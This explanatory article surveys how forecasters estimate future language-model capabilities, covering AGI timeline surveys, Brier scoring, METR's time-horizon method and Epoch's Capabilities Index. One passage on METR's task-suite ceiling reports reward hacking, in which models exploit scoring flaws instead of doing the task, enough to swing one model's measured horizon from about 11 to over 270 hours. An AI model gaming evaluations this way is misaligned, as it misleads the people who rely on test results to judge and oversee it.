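# How to reduce uncertainty about the future capabilities of large language models

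## What is being forecast and where the uncertainty comes from

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce text. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models, then train it further to follow instructions, write software and operate other programs. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are examples. Officials, investors and researchers try to forecast what later models will be able to do. Many of their forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system that matches people across most intellectual work.

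These forecasts differ by decades. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The median expert on a standing panel gave 2050, with a one-in-four chance of a date after 2065, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Anyone who has to act on these forecasts needs to know what evidence could narrow the gap, or at least show which forecasters to trust. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five groups of forecasters and judged none especially reliable.

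### Basic terms

A capability is what a model can do on a stated kind of task under stated test conditions. The definition includes the conditions because the same model can pass or fail a task depending on its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and prompts and sets its limits during a test.

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of the best known, MMLU, has questions in 57 subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, traces the history of MMLU scores. GPT-3 scored about 43% when the test was new, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many later models clustered in the high 80s. Researchers call this saturation, meaning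 that scores are so near the top that the benchmark no longer separates models.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Inference compute is the computation the model uses while answering or acting. More of either can raise performance, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much computation the testers allowed.

"Elicitation" has two meanings in this field. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure, such as a survey or a panel, for getting probabilities or estimates from people who know the subject. Done poorly, it misrepresents what those people believe. Capability elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance, for instance by trying several prompts or adding tools. The model looks less able than it is if testers do this badly.

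### Five sources of uncertainty

Forecasters can disagree about the target, the instrument, the drivers, the structure and the choices that people will make.

The target of a forecast is the capability or event being predicted. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked them for the year by which certain events would have a 50% chance of happening. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the answer was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the point at which machines could take over every occupation. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain by beliefs about the technology. The researchers who ran the survey do not know the full reason, but they think differences in definition and wording may contribute.

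Definitions of AGI vary just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews described it more loosely as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the 103 researchers it polled, 22.3% said AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

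Other forecasters choose a narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. One of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the median date at mid-2028. That date and the expert panel's 2050 can both be right, because they refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can also both be right. If a forecast doesn't define its milestone, nobody can determine whether it came true. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining it, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score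 it.

Forecasters measure progress with tests, and the results depend on the tasks in each test. The evaluation organisation METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. For the end of 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected a horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's software tasks at 80% success. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a horizon of years to decades for the same date, at 50% success, on fairly difficult software tasks whose results people can check easily and cheaply. The two forecasts differ in both success rate and tasks, which a single figure for AI's time horizon would hide.

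Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the capability being measured. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed answer options from MMLU questions and GPT-4 filled in the missing text correctly 57% of the time. This suggests that its training data may have contained the test. They also cite evidence that outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores than developers report.

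The drivers of progress are compute, algorithms and data. Training compute for the leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. Five more years of growth would multiply it by about 1,000 at the lower rate and nearly 7,800 at the higher rate. Data may run short before then. One estimate in the same review is that developers will exhaust the stock of high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032, and researchers do not yet know how far machine-generated text can replace it. Algorithmic progress is even harder to project because companies keep many of their improvements secret.

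Uncertainty about structure is uncertainty about whether a trend, or a link between inputs and results, will continue to hold. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) collects cases in which such a pattern did not hold. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne treated computers as limited to tasks for which a programmer could write rules covering every contingency. Deep learning then produced programs that work without such rules. A 2016 table of what AI could and could not do has no entry for programming, mathematics or question answering. Erdil accepts that extrapolation often works for tasks that models already do tolerably well, but argues that for tasks they cannot do at all, forecasters should reason from the difficulty of the task.

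Erdil bases his own estimate on the search by which evolution found the brain's learning algorithm, which physical limits cap at about 10⁴⁵ operations. AI researchers have so far used perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰. He assumes that the amount needed to find an algorithm as good as the brain's is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude in between. If cumulative compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the fifteen to nineteen remaining orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of around 20% of finding such an algorithm by then. He halves this for doubts about the model, then argues that the resulting 10% is too low because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The calculation usefully makes its assumptions visible, but the result depends heavily on them. With a ceiling of 10³⁶ and the same starting point of 10³⁰, the chance would be 50% before the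 halving.

Forecasts also depend on human choices about pauses, investment and law. Until August 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project had not settled whether their dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, and some had assumed none. They now make every date conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. A new law could therefore delay the automated coder without proving the forecast wrong, and a reader who wants an unconditional date has to add a separate estimate of the delay.

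Forecasts can also influence the choices they depend on. Gordon Moore said that his law about computer chips had become more or less self-fulfilling, because every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

Further research will reduce some of these uncertainties more than others. Forecasters can remove much of the uncertainty about the target by writing down a definition, and better tests can help reduce uncertainty about the instrument. Uncertainty about structure is the hardest to reduce, because a relation that has held for ten years can fail the next year.

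### Narrower forecasts and better calibrated ones

A narrow forecast puts most of its probability on a short span of years. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Forecasts can become narrower without becoming better calibrated. In December 2025, Hassabis thought AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026, his range was 2028 or 2029. The second range is much narrower, but that is not evidence that it is more accurate.

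A less confident forecast is sometimes the better one. The AI Futures Project's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. One author thought this too confident, given everything the model leaves out, and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Kokotajlo adjusted slightly in the other direction, because three methods of dating the milestone, based on METR's time horizons, company revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers, had produced similar answers. That agreement supports some added confidence, but less than agreement between three separate studies would, because he guessed the inputs to all three methods himself and all three feed the same model.

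The Brier score puts a number on accuracy. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose that four people forecast the same ten events, and seven of the events happen.

| Probabilities stated | Squared error on each of the 7 events that happen | Squared error on each of the 3 that do not | Brier score |
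|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every event | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% for every event | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% for every event | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
| 90% for the seven, 10% for the three | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The forecaster who says 70% each time is well calibrated and scores better than the one who always says 50%. The forecaster who says 95% scores worse than both, because three large errors outweigh seven very small ones. The last row shows why calibration alone is not enough. The 70% forecaster knows how many of the events will happen but not which ones, and most of the value of a forecast comes from distinguishing the events that will happen from those that won't.

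The score penalizes confident errors heavily. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting competitions, had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that experts in the field had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, so the squared errors were 0.95 and 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. One surprise does not prove poor calibration, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. Ten questions are also a small sample. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance will see five or fewer happen about 15% of the time.

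### Why long-range forecasts cannot yet be scored

Nobody can compute a Brier score for a forecast of AGI by 2050 until AGI arrives or the date passes. AGI is also a single event, so even a resolved forecast would supply only one data point. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, recently raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. Given an agreed definition of AGI, his squared error would be 0.12 if it arrives in time and 0.42 if it does not, but neither result would show much about his calibration. Older predictions offer little help because, as Sarma and colleagues note, most were informal and vague about their targets.

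Forecasters have demonstrated skill mainly over short periods. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Skill in one subject also doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with events and found that superforecasters, despite their success in geopolitics, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI forecasting programs now equal the best people on standard questions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists as an open problem how quickly that success fades on other kinds of questions.

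Confidence in a long-range forecast therefore has to come from indirect evidence, such as the accuracy of shorter forecasts by the same people. The expert panel forecast a horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, but METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. This suggests the panel underestimated near-term progress, although it bears on the 2050 median only to the extent that the near-term pace determines the later date.

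Better measurement and disclosure matter because forecasters are unsure even of the present. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI already speeds up programmers at the leading companies by a factor of two. He treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as something like a lower bound, while an internal survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 averaged four. A forecast that extrapolates from the current speed-up is subject to the same uncertainty. Developers hold much of the evidence that could reduce it, such as productivity measurements and records of code changes, and Sarma and colleagues propose that developers share this evidence with regulators or independent evaluators.

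## Tracking benchmark scores and task length over time

Forecasters often start by plotting successive models' benchmark scores against their release dates and extending the line. This works only while the benchmark can separate weaker models from stronger ones, and for many benchmarks that period is now short.

### Why single benchmarks make short trend lines

Most benchmark scores run from 0% to 100%. Real differences between models hardly show near the bottom, where models fail almost every task, or near the top, where the benchmark is saturated. Only the scores in between are much use for drawing a trend.

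Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, passed through that middle range in little more than a year. The best model solved about 5% of the problems when Epoch launched the set in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch corrected the problems in June 2026 and the set shrank from 50 to 43.

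A harder benchmark does not extend the trend from an older one, because the two sets of scores are not comparable. In an example from Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the scores for 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. By 2018, language models were outscoring people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

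Researchers have two main ways to build a longer series. They can estimate a common scale from many benchmarks, as Epoch does with its Capabilities Index, or express the difficulty of every task in the same unit from the start. METR does the latter, using the time a skilled person needs to complete each task.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97, mostly software problems that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning engineering problems of eight hours each. The researchers wrote the other 66, which take between one and 30 seconds, so that the chart could include models as weak as GPT-2. One of the easiest tasks is to pick the shell script from four file names. One that takes about an hour is to write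 a program that converts data files into another format, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every task.

The researchers then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary mean. Only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded on the two collections of longer tasks, so the recorded lengths reflect only the people who succeeded. The researchers used their own estimates for 21 tasks that had no human times.

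Next they ran each model about eight times on each task and counted every run as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, the pass mark is a level that represents human performance. They then fitted a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. With logarithms to base 2, the formula is:

*p* = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability. Each model has its own fitted values of *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

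The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. A straight line on that scale means a constant doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues estimated at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025.

People easily misread these figures. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model with that horizon doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes how GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results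 on the rest. Each task must also be a coherent piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks.

### The gap between 50% and 80% success

People who delegate work to a model usually need it to succeed more than half the time. The fitted curve gives a horizon for any success rate. Since σ(*x*) = 0.8 when *x* = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings below the 50% horizon.

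The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that, on METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings, which gives a β of 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41. The model's odds of success therefore fall by about a third each time the task length doubles.

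This curve is unusually flat. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of earlier models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between 0.54 and 0.69. The table compares Opus 4.5 with a hypothetical model that has the same 50% horizon and an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as that.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success, Claude Opus 4.5 (β ≈ 0.41) | Predicted success, hypothetical model (β ≈ 0.60) |
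|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 79% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 39% | 35% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 26% |

The two models would appear at the same point on METR's main chart, although the hypothetical one is clearly better for half-hour jobs. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. A forecaster who saw only the 50% chart would not have known that reliability on moderate tasks had barely improved.

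The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is too low a bar and that unreliability is the main weakness of these systems. When commentators worried in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's tasks, he replied that plenty of room remained at 80%. He was right, because the model's 80% horizon was only a few hours, far below the length of METR's longest tasks. He would also like results at 95% or 99%, but these horizons are hard to measure. Opus 4.5's curve implies a 95% horizon of just under two minutes, but that estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and Kwa and colleagues say their data cannot support confident estimates at such rates. According to METR, measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

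The choice of success rate has had less effect on how fast the horizon grows. In the original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same doubling time as the 50% horizon. METR expects similar growth at higher success rates but has not measured it.

### How the choice of period changes the forecast

If a horizon doubles every *D* days, it grows from *h*₀ to *h*₁ in *D* × log₂(*h*₁/*h*₀) days. Kwa and colleagues used a working month of 167 hours as their milestone and expected models to reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if the trend continued. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours. A 16-hour horizon would have to double 3.4 times to reach 167 hours.

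In January 2026, METR (2026) published version 1.1 of its task suite and doubling times of task length for three periods. The projected wait until models can complete tasks that take a person a working month differs greatly between the three doubling times.

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date, counting from 8 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
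| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 665 days | March 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 443 days | July 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 300 days | March 2027 |

The choice of period alone moves the date by a year. A recent period better reflects how developers now build models, but it contains fewer of them. Version 1.1 covers only 11 models that were the best available when released, so one or two unusual results can change the slope. A quoted rate is also hard to interpret unless its period is stated. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original paper's headline result was seven months.

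A rough backtest favours the faster rates. METR added o3 to its chart on 16 April 2025, and the model's horizon on the version 1.1 tasks was 121 minutes. At the original paper's rate of one doubling every 207 days, the best horizon would have been about 7.4 hours when METR added Mythos Preview 387 days later. METR's figure was at least 16 hours, more than double that projection. Kwa and colleagues had seen signs of faster growth, since o3 already lay above their trend line by more than chance would easily explain. The since-2024 rate, one doubling every 88.6 days, would have projected about 42 hours, which the result does not rule out because 16 hours is a lower bound. The backtest is a weaker test of this rate, because METR calculated it partly from models released during those 387 days.

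All these projections assume exponential growth. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. It rejected a logistic trend, which rises and then levels off, because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. However, the early part of a logistic trend looks just like an exponential, and at that stage small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the final level. The exponential's good fit therefore helps little in predicting when growth might slow.

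### Revisions to the series

Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon. They reasoned that an unusually easy or hard selection of tasks would raise or lower all the horizons together but leave the growth rate much the same.

METR could check this with version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. When METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. With older models lower and newer ones higher, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. In the working-month example, this change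 of tasks brings the date forward by almost four months.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a statistical penalty that discourages extreme values in a fit. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or about a month of growth at the since-2024 rate. An error that changes every horizon by the same percentage shifts a forecast date by a fixed amount, but an error in the doubling time shifts it further with every additional doubling. The doubling times in the table predate the correction.

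### The ceiling of the task suite

METR needs both easier and harder tasks to locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, but strong models now fail too few of its tasks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) discussed the result for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model's estimated horizon was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 11 months of growth at METR's fastest rate. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

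The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. In a progress report for February 2026, a month after releasing version 1.1, METR (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Models sometimes make the problem worse by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours under the strictest treatment of cheating, 71 hours under another and more than 270 hours under the most lenient. The highest figure is at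 least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, so the choice of scoring rule changed the result more than a year of growth at the fastest rate would. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of disputed runs can move the 50% point a long way.

METR responded with new evaluations of public models, presented on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the horizon is 40 hours, it would reach a working month after 2.1 doublings, or a little over seven months at that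 rate. This estimate is rough because the weekly figure is rounded and second-hand. That figure also cannot be read as a continuation of the May result, since the January revision showed how much a change of tasks can alter horizons.

METR has also tried a measure called the "expenditure horizon", which has no pass mark for models to exceed. It is the budget at which a person and an AI system cost the same to achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and more expensive above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps.

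METR estimated that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already fast version. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The measure combines labour, computing and running costs in one currency. Its weak point is the estimate of human cost, which METR based on interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates. METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

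By September 2026, METR was using a low-budget version of the speedrun as one of five tasks in its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Another task tests conceptual reasoning with a collection of rated arguments (METR, 2026).

### How far the tasks resemble real work

A more basic objection is that the tasks differ from most paid work, and a longer suite would not change that. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He cites differences that METR itself listed. Software scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. The model does not have to deal with other agents, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom carry a heavy penalty. He also criticises METR for timing a very small and unrepresentative group of people.

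Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection. They rated the longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is stronger evidence for the growth rate than for the horizons themselves. The evidence is limited, though, because even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

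The researchers also tested models on a small set of real code changes from METR's own projects. Contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as its maintainers did, and the models' results matched predictions based on the contractors' times. At that ratio, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to about one to three hours of a maintainer's work. If the ratio stays constant, models would reach a given horizon measured in maintainers' time 2.3 to 4.2 doublings later than the same horizon measured in contractors' time, a delay of roughly seven to twelve months at the rate since 2024. If the ratio grows as tasks lengthen, the delay will be longer. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a widening gap of this kind already appears in data on real research tasks at OpenAI.

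The growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from problems in public software projects, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, it doubled every 143 days among models released in 2024. The researchers used estimates of how long an experienced maintainer would need for each SWE-bench problem, and they suspect that these understate the time contractors would spend on the easier ones. This would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the measured growth too fast. In later work, METR found exponential growth in other fields too, but the lengths of the horizons differed greatly between fields. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

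The evaluations of November 2026 include tasks that require more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A possible reason is that developers train models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer, but is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue. These results show a gap at only one date, so forecasters will need several rounds of the same tests to learn whether it is closing.

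### The UK government's series for cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, also measured by the time a human expert would need. It first estimated a doubling time of 8 months and later revised this to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded the faster trend, as the institute reported in May 2026 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

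The revision makes a large difference to forecasts over a few years. Task length would grow eightfold in two years with the earlier estimate of an 8-month doubling time, but about 34-fold with the later estimate of 4.7 months.

AISI's series gives some support to METR's finding that growth has sped up, because a different organisation found the same pattern in a narrower field. The support is limited because METR's suite also includes cybersecurity, and both programmes concentrate on technical work with a clear test of success. It is also too early to know what the latest results mean for the growth rate. A model that lands above the trend may reflect a lasting acceleration or a single jump, and forecasts based on these two readings would differ greatly after a few more doublings.

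## Placing scores from different tests on one scale

Epoch AI uses scores on dozens of existing benchmarks to estimate a single capability number for each model, rather than measuring tasks by how long they take people. This requires little new testing, since other people have already run most of the tests, and it covers more subjects than METR's software tasks. The drawback is that the number has no natural meaning.

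### The statistical model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The researchers work at Epoch and Google DeepMind, and DeepMind paid for the study. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function that METR also uses. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. If all the questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep and scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a small range of capability. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives a shallower slope.

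Take an old benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a new one with a difficulty of 3, both with a slope of 1.

| Capability of the model | Score on the old benchmark (D = 0) | Score on the new benchmark (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |

The same improvement adds 7 percentage points on the old benchmark and 23 on the new one. Someone who followed only the old benchmark might think progress had nearly stopped.

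Researchers can also run the calculation in reverse to compare models that never took the same test, using another model that took both. Suppose the old benchmark's difficulty is 0 and a model scores 88% on it, so its capability is 2. If that model scores 27% on the new benchmark, the new benchmark's difficulty must be 3. A later model that takes only the new benchmark and scores 50% has a capability of 3, and would have scored about 95% on the old one.

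Real scores never fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because these link the benchmarks only weakly. Epoch had run only five of the benchmarks itself. The other scores came from outside sources, often with different harnesses, so some of the apparent differences between models are due to the harnesses.

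The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. The researchers therefore gave one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 was at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch has since rescaled the index, and GPT-5 is now at about 150. That doesn't make it 50% more capable than a model at 100, just as 30°C is not 50% hotter than 20°C. Luke Emberson, a researcher at Epoch, noted when the index came out that it had no human baseline and no value that corresponds to AGI.

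A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average. That is good enough for a general trend, but forecasts of a specific skill also need tests of that skill. The difficulty estimates are weakest for the newest benchmarks, because when nearly every model scores close to zero, researchers can tell that a test is hard but not how hard.

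### The pace of progress on the index

On the original scale, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the rescaled index, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rate at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In September 2026, Epoch estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, 17 points more than GPT-5 had scored 13 months earlier, so there was no sign of a slowdown.

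The scores of individual models are less certain. In the table that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 15 points a year, that interval spans more than five months of progress. If two models are only a few points apart, their order may be wrong.

Old scores also change between editions of the index. Epoch estimates all the values together, so a new benchmark can change the estimated difficulty of the others and the score of every model. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 additions to its benchmark collection, seven of which feed into the index. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. That difference equals only about ten days of progress, but it could decide a bet on whether a model will reach a given score, so the bet's terms should specify the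 edition.

Ho and colleagues tested how much their estimate of the growth rate depended on the choice of benchmarks. They removed a random selection of benchmarks, fitted the model again, and repeated this 100 times. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 0.42.

They also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to well-known tests. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers report than on other benchmarks. This difference equals less than three months of progress and could be due to chance.

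### Testing for a change of pace

To look for an acceleration, the same researchers fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint, using the breakpoint date that gave the best fit. That date was April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold.

They also tried the method on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. With moderate noise, it could detect a real doubling within two or three months. But it also gave a false alarm in an average of 38% of cases where there was no acceleration. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, a positive result would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. The researchers recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

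Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it tests predictions. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from one straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, to the early part of a series. They used each curve to predict the later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months. Forecasters need this kind of backtest, although this one covers a short period.

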